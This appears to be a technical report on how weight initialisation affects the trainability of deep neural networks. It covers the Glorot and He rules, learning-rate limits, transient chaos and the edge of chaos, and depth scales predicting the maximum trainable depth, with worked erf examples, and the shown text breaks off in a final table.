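# Predicting whether deep networks will train: initialisation, early training and transient chaos

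## Why the starting weights of a deep network matter

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function gives useful outputs, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word of a text. Training nearly always starts from random values, and choosing these values is called *initialisation*.

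The starting weights matter most when the network is deep, meaning that it passes its input through many layers in a row. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, observed that researchers seem to have had no success with deep multi-layer networks before 2006, and they attributed part of the trouble to the usual random starting weights. Networks can now have hundreds of layers, and the difficulty remains. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, write that with a poor initialisation, information fades as it passes through the layers or grows until it becomes unstable.

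Since 2016, researchers have studied whether measurements on an untrained network, or during its first few training steps, can forecast how training will go. This might be possible if the starting weights determine what happens to signals inside the network. The appeal is that such measurements can take far less time than training. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, needed three to four weeks to train each of their large image classifiers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, report that typical measurements at initialisation take 10 to 700 milliseconds per network for small image classifiers.

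### How a network computes and how it learns

The simplest deep network is the fully connected one. It has L layers of N neurons each; L is the depth and N the width. Every neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of all the neurons in the layer below and adds a bias. The result is the neuron's *pre-activation*, z. An activation function φ then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output. For neuron i in layer l:

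zᵢˡ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼˡ φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹) + bᵢˡ

The first layer uses the raw inputs in place of φ(z). Two activation functions recur in this report: tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. φ cannot be a straight line, because any stack of layers would then reduce to a single layer.

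The standard method, in the notation of *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016), draws each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer below, and each bias from one with mean 0 and variance σ_b². Dividing by N stops the variance of a pre-activation from growing with the width of the network. A pre-activation is a sum of N random terms plus a bias, so its variance is N × σ_w²/N times the mean square of the outputs below, plus σ_b², and N cancels. This leaves two parameters to choose, σ_w and σ_b. The randomness is necessary because if all the neurons in a layer started with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and stay identical.

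To train the network, one needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on the training data. *Gradient descent* computes the derivative of the loss E with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little way downhill:

W ← W − η ∂E/∂W

The step size η is called the learning rate. Most people estimate the derivative from a small batch of examples at each step, which is called *stochastic* gradient descent.

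*Backpropagation* is the procedure that computes all these derivatives in one backward sweep. Write δᵢˡ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation zᵢˡ. The chain rule of calculus gives

δᵢˡ = φ′(zᵢˡ) Σⱼ Wⱼᵢˡ⁺¹ δⱼˡ⁺¹

and the derivative for a single weight Wᵢⱼˡ is then δᵢˡ φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹), the error signal arriving from above times the forward signal arriving from below. The same random weights therefore act twice. They carry the input up through the layers, and they carry the correction back down.

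### Why depth is dangerous

Suppose each layer multiplies the size of the signal by β, so that L layers multiply it by β^L. An error of ten per cent per layer is harmless in a network of three layers, where the total factor is 0.73 for β = 0.9 and 1.33 for β = 1.1. The same error ruins a network of 100 layers, because the factor becomes about 0.00003 or 14,000.

The backward sweep has the same problem, since it is also a product over layers. If the error signal shrinks on its way down, the result is *vanishing gradients*, where the lower layers receive almost no correction and training stalls. If it grows, the result is *exploding gradients*, where the first few updates can move the weights far from useful values.

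He and colleagues analysed a real image classifier with ten convolutional layers (layers that apply one small set of weights at every position in the image). Its builders had drawn every weight with a standard deviation of 0.01, but the right values, by the calculation below, lay between 0.021 and 0.059. These modest gaps multiply between the tenth layer and the second, shrinking the gradient to about 1/17,000 of its proper size.

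Comparing the sizes of the weight gradients across layers can easily hide the problem. Glorot and Bengio found that the error signals δ shrank from layer to layer while the weight gradients stayed roughly the same size throughout the network. Each weight gradient is the product of a forward signal, which shrinks on the way up, and a backward signal, which shrinks on the way down. In a nearly linear network of constant width, this product is therefore the same in every layer, but it is too small in all of them.

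### The Glorot and He rules

The obvious remedy is to choose the weight variance so that β is close to 1. Glorot and Bengio did this for activation functions such as tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero. Take a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs. On the way up, the layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n_in × Var(W). On the way down it multiplies the variance of the error signal by n_out × Var(W). Both products should equal 1, which is impossible unless the two widths agree, so the *Glorot rule* (also known as Xavier initialisation) settles on a compromise:

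Var(W) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

The usual heuristic until then drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives them a variance of 1/(3n). Each layer therefore cut the variance of the signal to a third, and five layers cut it to 1/243. Glorot and Bengio compared this heuristic with the new rule on tanh networks with five hidden layers, choosing the learning rate separately for each network. On synthetic pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, the new rule reduced the test error from 27.15% to 15.60%. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it reduced the error only slightly, from 1.76% to 1.64%.

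ReLU breaks the assumption of a straight line, because it sets about half of the pre-activations to zero. He and colleagues redid the calculation. If the pre-activations are symmetric around zero, the mean square of the outputs is half the variance of the pre-activations, so each layer multiplies the variance by ½ × n_in × Var(W). The *He rule* cancels the half:

Var(W) = 2 / n_in

In a network of constant width N, the Glorot rule amounts to σ_w² = 1 and the He rule to σ_w² = 2, with all biases at zero. Under the Glorot rule, the signal in a ReLU network shrinks by a factor of √2 at every layer, and so by a factor of about 33,000 over 30 layers.

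Both rules control the size of a single signal, but whether two different inputs remain distinguishable depends on which side of an order-to-chaos transition σ_w and σ_b fall on.

Checks of this kind are still part of building large models. *Transformers*, the networks behind today's language models, have safeguards that a plain stack of layers lacks: normalisation steps that rescale the signal, and *residual connections*, through which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Even so, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tested randomly initialised language models by passing 50 documents through them and computing a "growth exponent", the logarithm of the final layer's signal size divided by the first layer's, all divided by the number of layers. It computed the same measure for gradients. The ideal value is 0; multiplying the signal by 0.9 at each layer would give about −0.11,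 and by 1.1 about +0.10. Partly because of these results, the OLMo 2 developers replaced an initialisation that gave later layers smaller weights with one that drew every parameter with a standard deviation of 0.02, and training became more stable.

Residual connections change what counts as a good starting scale. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, trained transformers from weights far smaller than usual. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, their standard deviation was about 0.0005, against 0.022 under the ordinary scaling. With weights that small, a network without residual connections would lose its signal at once. These models reached a lower loss than the standard ones, by about 0.05 at 0.1 billion parameters but only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. After changes to a constant in the normalisation step and to the attention mechanism, the gain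 also held at the larger size, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 2.7% to 7.6%. Even smaller weights raised the loss again, because each layer then added almost nothing to its input. The starting scale in a transformer therefore also has to strike a balance, between each layer's contribution and the residual path around it.

### The limit on the learning rate

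The starting weights also determine how sharply the loss curves at the first step, and the curvature restricts the learning rate. The simplest case has a single weight w and a quadratic loss with its minimum at w*:

E = ½ λ (w − w*)²

Here λ is the curvature. The derivative is λ(w − w*), so each step of gradient descent multiplies the error w − w* by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1, and training diverges when η exceeds 2/λ.

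With λ = 10 the limit is 0.2. A learning rate of 0.19 multiplies the error by −0.9 at each step, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other and gets closer each time. A rate of 0.21 multiplies the error by −1.1, so each jump lands further away than the last. After 100 steps the size of the error has changed by a factor of about 0.00003 at 0.19 and 14,000 at 0.21, the same factors as for the 100 layers above.

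The loss of a network with many weights curves by different amounts in different directions, and the direction with the greatest curvature limits the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1, where the limit is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, gradient descent converges in both directions. At 0.11, it still converges in the direction with curvature 1 but diverges in the other, so it diverges overall. For a real network, the largest curvature at a given point is called the *sharpness*, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

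The quadratic approximation only partly describes how deep networks train. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set and found that the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η. The weights then began to oscillate, as the formula predicts, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed just above 2/η while the loss continued to fall unevenly. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, 2026) describes a different failure of the approximation in language models. Where the curvature is negative, 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 at every learning rate, so the approximation always diverges, yet the actual training remains stable. The value 2/λ at initialisation is therefore best treated as an estimate of the learning rate at which instability begins.

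### What a measurement could predict, and how to judge it

Asking whether a network will train well combines three questions: whether the training error falls, how fast it falls, and how well the network generalises, that is, performs on data it did not train on. He and colleagues' comparison of the two initialisation rules shows that the answers can differ. Their 30-layer ReLU network learned under the He rule and stalled completely under the Glorot rule. A 22-layer network learned under both, but started improving earlier under the He rule. For a 14-layer network, the choice made almost no difference to the final error on the ImageNet photographs, which was 33.82% with the He rule and 33.90% with the Glorot rule. The 30-layer network could learn under the He rule, but its final error was 38.56%, clearly worse than the 14-layer network's.

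The first two questions are hard to separate, since a network that learns slowly enough looks like one that cannot learn. A claim that a network is *trainable* therefore has to specify the number of steps, the optimiser and the learning rate with which it can reach low training error. Generalisation is more distinct from both. Schoenholz and colleagues, who state explicitly that they were studying trainability, report that their networks reached 100% training accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but test accuracies of 98% and 55% respectively.

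A measurement must come before the outcome to count as a predictor, but a large literature on generalisation measures networks that have already finished training. Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, objects that a correlation between, for example, the gradient of the loss and the error is not very surprising when both come from the same trained weights, and that by then one can simply measure the test error. Measurements from the first steps of training do count as predictors, but they take more computation than those at initialisation and must be useful enough to justify it.

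A predictor should also work on networks that weren't used to choose it, and an average over many networks can hide bad failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested how well 24 measures predicted which of two training runs would generalise better, using more than 1.6 million pairs of runs. Several did well on average, but for each measure there was some change of settings under which it picked the worse run every time. Most of the measures used information from the trained network, which isn't available at initialisation.

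Then there is the learning rate, which I take to be the commonest way for a comparison to go wrong.

Philipp points out that an architecture's performance always depends on the training procedure, and knows of two well-known papers whose results suffered significantly from poor tuning. For example, with a quadratic loss and a learning rate of 0.15, a problem with curvature 10 converges and one with curvature 20 diverges, although the second converges at 0.075. Someone who trained both only at 0.15 would wrongly conclude that curvature determines whether learning is possible, when it only determines which learning rate to use. Tuning the rate separately for each network, as Glorot and Bengio did, avoids this mistake. Schoenholz and colleagues searched over learning rates in powers of ten, but used one rate for all their networks up to about 200 layers and another for the deeper ones.

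Finally, a predictor should beat simple alternatives such as counting the parameters, which requires no theory. Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so any score that grows with size will correlate with accuracy. The survey *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) compared many scores computed without training and found that they were not necessarily better than the number of parameters or of arithmetic operations. Three years later, Yang and colleagues found no single score that reliably beat those two counts both among networks that differ in size and among networks that differ in wiring.

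## Transient chaos in networks with random weights

The Glorot and He rules keep a single signal at a steady size, but a network also has to keep different inputs apart. If a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 reach the last layer as nearly the same numbers, the output can hardly differ between them. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated what random weights do to a pair of inputs, and then to a whole curve of inputs. They found that the layers make inputs more alike in one range of settings and drive nearby inputs apart in another.

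The method came from physics, where Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers analysed in 1988 how chaos arises in random recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. In the networks this report covers, signals pass only from one layer to the next, so layers take the place of time steps.

### The size of one signal

Suppose the outputs of layer l are already known and only the next layer's weights and biases are random. Every pre-activation in layer l+1 is then a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and the variance worked out earlier:

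Var(zᵢˡ⁺¹) = σ_w² × (1/N) Σⱼ φ(zⱼˡ)² + σ_b²

As Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, points out, this formula is exact at any width. The approximation comes in the next step. In a very wide layer the average over neurons hardly differs from the expected value for one neuron, and the pre-activations in layer l are Gaussian with mean square qˡ. Mean-field theory therefore replaces the sum with an expectation over a standard Gaussian variable ζ:

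qˡ⁺¹ = σ_w² E[φ(√qˡ ζ)²] + σ_b²

Poole and colleagues call this the length map, because q is the squared length of the vector of pre-activations divided by N. The map is deterministic, so two very wide networks with the same σ_w and σ_b but different random weights produce the same sequence of q values from the same starting value.

The fixed point q* is a value that the map leaves unchanged. For tanh with no biases and σ_w below 1, the only fixed point is 0, and every signal shrinks toward zero. When σ_w is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until they reach a common nonzero length, because tanh passes small numbers almost unchanged and flattens large ones. With any nonzero bias, tanh has a single stable fixed point above zero. In simulated tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the lengths often settled within 4 layers.

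### The similarity of two inputs

Now send two inputs through the same network. Both meet the same weights and biases, so the calculation above also gives the covariance of their pre-activations: σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)] + σ_b². Here u and u′ are Gaussian variables with the variances and the correlation that the two inputs have in the layer below. Since the lengths settle so quickly, one can set both to q* and divide by it. This gives the correlation map:

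cˡ⁺¹ = f(cˡ), where f(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)] + σ_b²) / q*

The value c = 1 is always a fixed point, because identical inputs stay identical. The behaviour of nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of f at that point. By a standard identity for Gaussian averages (Price's theorem), the derivative of E[φ(u)φ(u′)] with respect to c is q* E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)]. The factor q* cancels, leaving

f′(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)]

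At c = 1 the two variables coincide, and the slope is

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²]

The squared distance between the two inputs, per neuron, is 2q*(1 − c), so each layer multiplies a small squared distance by the stretch factor χ₁. This is because the activation function multiplies a small difference at each neuron by the local slope φ′, and the random weights then multiply the mean square of these differences by σ_w².

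### The ordered phase, the chaotic phase and the line between them

If χ₁ is below 1, a small difference between inputs shrinks at every layer. This is the ordered phase, with c* = 1. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) plots the outputs of ordered networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons over a square of inputs. The outputs are almost constant.

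If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate and c* is below 1. The separation can't grow forever because the lengths stay at q*, and two inputs that began almost identical end up as different as any other pair.

The value of c* depends on the balance between weights and biases. Biases make inputs more alike because every input receives the same ones. Larger weights push the pre-activations into the curved parts of tanh, which do not scale differences between inputs proportionally. At a fixed bias variance, increasing σ_w therefore lowers c* in a tanh network from 1 to intermediate values, and eventually to near 0, where the layers make any two inputs almost orthogonal.

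The edge of chaos, χ₁ = 1, is a line in the plane of σ_w² and σ_b². To find a point on it, one can choose q* first and solve for the two variances:

σ_w² = 1 / E[φ′²],  σ_b² = q* − E[φ²] / E[φ′²]

For tanh the line starts at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, and q* increases along it. (At finite width it lies at slightly larger weight variances.)

Strictly speaking, chaos is a property of systems that run forever. Hayou and colleagues note that a chaotic network of infinite width and depth would compute a function that is discontinuous at every input. A real network has L layers, so nearby inputs stop separating after L steps and the output remains continuous. Poole and colleagues call this *transient* chaos. Related work uses the term differently. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes its use for recurrent networks of finite size, where it refers to long chaotic periods before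 the activity settles. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) is about weights that move chaotically over training steps.

### Three networks with the same signal size

For most activation functions a computer has to evaluate the averages numerically. The error function, erf, is an exception. It is an S-shaped curve much like tanh, and Tirer, Bruna and Giryes (2020), in *Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks*, quote exact formulas for it that go back to Williams in 1996. For two inputs of size q and correlation c they give

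E[φ(u)φ(u′)] = (2/π) arcsin(2qc / (1 + 2q))

E[φ′(√q ζ)²] = (4/π) / √(1 + 4q)

At q = 1/2 and c = 1, the arcsine is that of 1/2, which is π/6, so the mean square output is exactly 1/3. A network then has q* = 1/2 whenever σ_w²/3 + σ_b² = 1/2. The mean square slope is 4/(π√3), or about 0.735. Three choices of the variances satisfy the condition and fall on different sides of the transition:

- an ordered network, with σ_w² = 1.2, σ_b² = 0.1 and χ₁ ≈ 0.882;
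- a critical network, with σ_w² ≈ 1.360, σ_b² ≈ 0.047 and χ₁ = 1;
- a chaotic network, with σ_w² = 1.5, σ_b² = 0 and χ₁ ≈ 1.103.

Someone who looked only at the size of the signal could not tell these networks apart. Their correlation maps do differ:

f(c) = (4σ_w²/π) arcsin(c/2) + 2σ_b²

If two inputs start with correlation 0.5, applying the map 50 times raises their correlation to 0.9994 in the ordered network, leaving very little difference between them. The correlation falls to about 0.06 in the chaotic network and rises to about 0.9 in the critical network. Inputs that start some distance apart become more alike even at the edge of chaos, because χ₁ = 1 preserves only very small distances. But they do so slowly, since in deep layers 1 − c shrinks roughly as 6/l instead of exponentially.

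The same formulas explain why lengths settle faster than correlations. Poole and colleagues found that correlations typically take about 20 layers to approach their fixed point, compared with 4 for lengths. Schoenholz and colleagues traced the gap to the curvature of the activation function. Near q*, each layer multiplies an error in q by χ₁ + σ_w² E[φ″φ], and for tanh the second term is always negative. For erf at q* = 1/2, the sum is exactly half of χ₁. At the critical point, where small differences between inputs do not shrink, the network therefore halves an error in q at every layer, leaving about 6% of it after 4 layers.

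### A circle of inputs

Comparing two inputs measures how far apart the network moves them, but not what shape it gives to the points between them. To study that shape, Poole and colleagues followed a circle through the network. As an angle θ runs from 0 to 2π, the pre-activations in layer 1 trace a circle of squared radius q* per neuron. Every later layer turns this circle into another closed curve.

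Two numbers describe the curve near a point. The metric g is the squared speed, per neuron, at which the point moves as θ increases. The curvature k is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there, scaled so that it does not depend on N. At the start, g = q* and k² = 1/q*. Each layer then changes them by

gˡ⁺¹ = χ₁ gˡ

(kˡ⁺¹)² = (kˡ)² / χ₁ + 3χ₂ / χ₁²

where χ₂ = σ_w² E[φ″(√q* ζ)²] measures how strongly the activation function bends.

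The metric scales as the square of distance, so each layer multiplies the length of the curve by √χ₁. After 50 layers, the curve is 1.103²⁵ ≈ 11.5 times its original length in the chaotic erf network and 4% of its original length in the ordered network.

Stretching alone would also flatten the curve, as inflating a balloon flattens its surface. The term k²/χ₁ describes this flattening. With a linear activation function, χ₂ is 0 and the curve's curvature would fall by the same factor as its length grew. A nonlinear activation function adds new curvature at every layer. In the chaotic phase, this gain balances the loss from stretching at k² = 3χ₂ / (χ₁(χ₁ − 1)). In the chaotic erf network, k rises from 1.4 to about 4.4, whereas stretching alone would reduce it to 0.12.

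The curve becomes exponentially longer while its curvature approaches a constant, so it has to make exponentially many turns. One can measure this by the total angle through which its direction swings on one trip around, which is 2π for a circle. Per unit of θ the direction turns at the rate k√g, and the two recursions combine into

(k²g)ˡ⁺¹ = (k²g)ˡ + 3(χ₂/χ₁) gˡ

Each layer adds an amount proportional to the metric. In the chaotic phase that amount grows exponentially, in the ordered phase it dies away, and at the edge it is the same at every layer. For the three erf networks, 50 layers give these results:

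| Network | χ₁ | Correlation of two inputs that start at 0.5 | Length of the curve, relative to the start | Total turning, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.882 | 0.9994 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| Critical | 1 | 0.895 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Chaotic | 1.103 | 0.057 | 11.5 | 36 |

Poole and colleagues found that the recursions agreed with simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. As depth increases, the number of bends in the curves grows while their radius stays constant. Poole and colleagues warn that projecting these high-dimensional curves into two dimensions makes the bends seem to get tighter with depth.

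They also traced decision boundaries from the last layer back to the input layer. A linear classifier on the last layer separates two classes with a flat boundary. At the input layer, that boundary is a curved surface, and its curvature in some directions grew exponentially with the number of layers.

### Depth compared with width

Could a shallow network bend a curve as much if it were wide enough? Poole and colleagues proved a limit on the length for a single hidden layer, whatever its weights. Suppose the activation function never decreases and its outputs span a range R, which is 2 for tanh and erf. As the input goes once around a circle, the pre-activation of each neuron rises once and falls once. The neuron's output therefore moves by at most 2R = 4 in total. The curve cannot be longer than the sum of these movements, 4N for N neurons, or 4√N after the same scaling by √N as above. (The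 paper prints 2√N for this case, but its own theorem gives 4√N.)

The shallow network needs four times as many neurons to double this limit, whereas the chaotic erf network doubles the length of the curve with about 14 more layers.

The theorem limits only length, which on its own is a poor measure of complexity. Scaling up a straight segment tenfold makes it longer but no more complicated. Total turning is unaffected by scaling, but the theorem does not limit it. The theorem therefore does not prove the paper's broader claim that no shallow network can efficiently compute these functions.

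An experiment by Poole and colleagues partly supports the broader statement. They fed points on a circle to deep and shallow random networks, then fitted weighted sums of the outputs to waves of different frequencies. Only the deep networks could reproduce high frequencies. Widening a network with one hidden layer to 10,000 neurons did not reduce its error at those frequencies.

### Why ReLU has a single critical point

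For tanh and erf, one can compensate for larger weights with larger biases. Both increase q*, which pushes the neurons into the flatter parts of the curve and reduces the average slope, so a whole line of settings has χ₁ = 1. ReLU has no flatter parts to move into. Its slope is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, however large they are, so the mean square slope is always 1/2 and

χ₁ = σ_w²/2

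The edge therefore requires σ_w² = 2. At that value the length map is qˡ⁺¹ = qˡ + σ_b², so q grows without limit unless σ_b is 0. This leaves only the point σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0, which is the He rule. Hayou and colleagues call it a "weak" edge of chaos because the signal keeps its initial size instead of converging to a common q*.

Nor does ReLU have a chaotic phase in the sense above. *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022) gives the ReLU average in closed form, and with zero biases it leads to the correlation map

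f(c) = (1/π) [c(π − arccos c) + √(1 − c²)]

The weight variance does not affect how the angle between two signals changes from layer to layer. When the variance is above its critical value, the distance between the signals grows only because the signals grow, and the angle between them still shrinks. Even two orthogonal inputs have a correlation of 1/π ≈ 0.32 after one layer, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

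Exponential growth does not occur in all networks that people use. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, proved that ReLU networks initialised with the He rule do not lengthen curves on average, contrary to the widespread belief that length grows exponentially with depth. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the average factor is close to exp(−(5/8) Σ 1/n), where the sum runs over the widths n of the hidden layers. For 50 hidden layers of 20 neurons, this is about 0.21. They also found that an earlier lower bound had been printed without a factor of 2, which made the length seem to grow exponentially under the He rule. Multiplying all weights and biases by a constant C multiplies the length by C^L, so weights that are too large can easily produce exponential growth. These results are consistent with those of Poole and colleagues, who showed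 growth in the chaotic phase of networks with S-shaped activation functions. The He rule gives χ₁ = 1, where their recursion also predicts no growth.

Caesar notes that activation functions with a nonzero value at zero, such as the sigmoid, have no edge of chaos, because it would require a negative bias variance. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, does have an edge of chaos, but along the first part of that line the signal size is unstable and drifts upwards with depth.

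### Mixing two activation functions

ReLU's kink at zero is inconvenient when one needs second derivatives, for example when a network has to satisfy a differential equation. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, tried to get ReLU's steady signal size from smooth functions. They assign each neuron an activation function at random and keep it fixed. A share p of the neurons use Swish, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the rest use tanh.

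In a wide layer where a fraction p of the units are Swish and the rest are tanh, the mean square output is the weighted average of the outputs for the two kinds. For a small signal q, these are q − 2q² for tanh and q/4 + (3/16)q² for Swish, up to higher powers of q. With no biases, and with the weight variance chosen so that vanishingly small signals keep their size, the q² terms determine whether the signal grows or shrinks over many layers. The tanh term makes it shrink and the Swish term makes it grow, and they cancel when (3/16)p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 32/35 ≈ 0.91.

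In simulations with 500 neurons per layer and 20 layers, the signal kept its size at about p = 0.83. Lesser and Chowdhury attribute the gap to the size of the inputs, because the formula assumes a very small signal and theirs had a mean square of 1. When they reduced the mean square to 0.05, the critical share rose to about 0.89. The growth rate of small differences changed sign at the same shares. It was negative with more tanh and positive with more Swish, so this is also a transition from order to chaos. Mixing ReLU with tanh produces no such transition, because ReLU has no q² term to offset the one from tanh, and even a small share of tanh neurons makes the signal decay.

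They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Test accuracy was best at an intermediate share of Swish, which was closer to the critical share of 0.83 on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST. This is weak evidence that criticality was the cause, because a small error in signal size can barely accumulate over two layers, as Lesser and Chowdhury explain, and because they used the same learning rate for every mixture. A mixture may also help for reasons unrelated to depth. In a larger network trained with half of its labels scrambled, mixtures near the critical share reached their best test accuracy sooner than mostly-Swish networks and kept it longer than mostly-tanh ones. Lesser and Chowdhury attribute this to neurons of different kinds being less able to memorise wrong labels together.

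### What the 2016 paper left open

Poole and colleagues measured *expressivity*, the complexity of the functions a network can compute. They did not train their deep networks. In the frequency experiment, they fitted only a weighted sum of the final outputs and kept the random weights below it fixed. Their results show that chaotic networks compute complicated functions at initialisation, but not whether gradient descent can make such networks useful.

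In their appendix, Poole and colleagues slightly changed the weights of a single layer near the input and calculated how much the function at the top changed. In the chaotic phase, the difference grows from layer to layer by nearly the same recursion that separates two inputs. They present this as another sign of expressivity, since small changes in the weights give access to many different functions. But it is also a reason for doubt, because a training step is a small change in the weights too. If that step drastically changes the output, the gradient used to choose it is a poor guide. The stretch factor χ₁ also governs the size of the gradients as they pass back down through the layers. Schoenholz and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the expressivity paper, later trained networks on both sides of the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases.

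## Predicting the maximum trainable depth

As inputs pass through a random network, the correlation between any two of them approaches the fixed point c*. Once it gets there, later layers contain almost no information about how similar the inputs were at the start. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated how many layers this takes and proposed that this number limits how deep a trainable network can be. To test this, they trained networks over a grid of depths and weight variances.

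### Two depth scales

Start with a single input whose signal size is q* + ε, where ε is small. The length map contains the square of φ(√(q* + ε) ζ), and √(q* + ε) is close to √q* + ε/(2√q*). To first order, the map therefore multiplies ε by

(σ_w²/√q*) E[ζ φ(√q* ζ) φ′(√q* ζ)]

For a standard Gaussian variable ζ, E[ζ g(ζ)] = E[g′(ζ)]. Applying this rule to the product φφ′ gives the multiplier from the previous section, χ₁ + σ_w² E[φ″φ].

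If each layer multiplies a quantity by some number r between 0 and 1, after l layers it has shrunk to r^l, which is the same as e^(−l/ξ) with ξ = −1/ln r. The depth scale for the size of a single signal is therefore

ξ_q = −1 / ln(χ₁ + σ_w² E[φ″φ])

A pair of inputs works the same way. If their correlation is c* + ε, the next layer multiplies ε by the slope of the correlation map at c*. This gives the correlation depth scale:

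ξ_c = −1 / ln f′(c*), where f′(c*) = σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)]

In the ordered phase, c* is 1 and the slope there is χ₁, so ξ_c = −1/ln χ₁, which grows without limit as χ₁ approaches 1. In the chaotic phase, the slope at c = 1 is above 1, but the pair's correlation converges to a lower value where the slope is below 1, so ξ_c is finite again.

For the three erf networks, f′(c) = (4σ_w²/π)/√(4 − c²). The ordered network has a slope of 0.882 at c* = 1, so ξ_c is about 8 layers. The chaotic network has no biases, so c* = 0. The slope there is 3/π ≈ 0.955, and ξ_c is about 22 layers. ξ_q is between 1 and 2 layers in all three networks, so it is safe to treat the signal size as settled while the correlation is still changing.

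Schoenholz and colleagues checked these formulas by iterating the maps for many values of σ_w² and σ_b² and fitting exponentials to the results. The fits were good, but the check only tests the first-order expansion because it involves no actual network.

### Gradients on the way down

To follow the error signal δ, square the backpropagation formula and average over the random weights. The sum over the N neurons above contributes N × σ_w²/N = σ_w² times their mean square error signal, and the local slope contributes E[φ′²]. Together these factors are χ₁, so in a network of constant width

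E[(δˡ)²] = χ₁ E[(δˡ⁺¹)²]

Squared gradients therefore vanish exponentially in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase and keep their size at the edge. Over 100 layers, the ordered erf network shrinks them to about 4 millionths of their size, and the chaotic one multiplies them by about 17,500. The gradients of the weights change by the same factor, because the forward signal stays at q*. (In Glorot and Bengio's networks the forward signal shrank too, which hid the problem.)

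This agrees with Poole and colleagues' finding that, in the chaotic phase, the effect of slightly changing one layer's weights grows from layer to layer.

The derivation assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, although both passes use the same weights. To test whether this matters, Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients on MNIST in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons. The gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at rates close to the predicted ones. The largest deviations were near the edge of chaos, which they attribute mainly to the finite size of the networks.

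They also calculated how closely the gradients for two different inputs agree. Once the correlation has settled, each layer multiplies the average product of the two error signals by f′(c*). In the chaotic erf network, each layer multiplies this product by 0.955 and the squared error signal of each input by 1.103. The correlation between the two error signals is therefore multiplied by 0.866 per layer, which makes it about 1.8 million times smaller after 100 layers. Knowing which change to the lower layers helps with one input is then almost no use for predicting what would help with another.

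### The training experiments

Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesised that a network can train only if information about the inputs passes forward through it and information about the gradients passes backward. They calculated that this requires a depth L not much larger than ξ_c.

They trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with σ_b² = 0.05 and σ_w² from 1 to 4. At this bias variance, the edge of chaos is at σ_w² ≈ 1.76. They used a learning rate of 0.001 for stochastic gradient descent (0.0001 above about 200 layers) and 0.00001 for RMSProp, which scales the step separately for each weight. They recorded the training accuracy after a fixed number of steps, such as 200 and 14,000 steps of gradient descent on MNIST, 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and 300 steps of RMSProp on MNIST.

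They drew the curves L = ξ_c, 2ξ_c and so on up to 6ξ_c on a plot of the first of these runs. Networks appeared to train up to a depth of about 6ξ_c. The 6ξ_c curve matched the other runs too, and networks nearer the edge learned faster. They concluded that the limit is universal, meaning it depends on the architecture but not on the dataset, the optimiser or the length of training. At a depth of 6ξ_c, the difference between a pair's correlation and c* has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400.

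For the erf networks the rule gives:

| Network | χ₁ | ξ_c (layers) | 6ξ_c (layers) | Change in squared gradient over 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.882 | 8 | 48 | × 0.000004 |
| Critical | 1 | infinite | no limit | × 1 |
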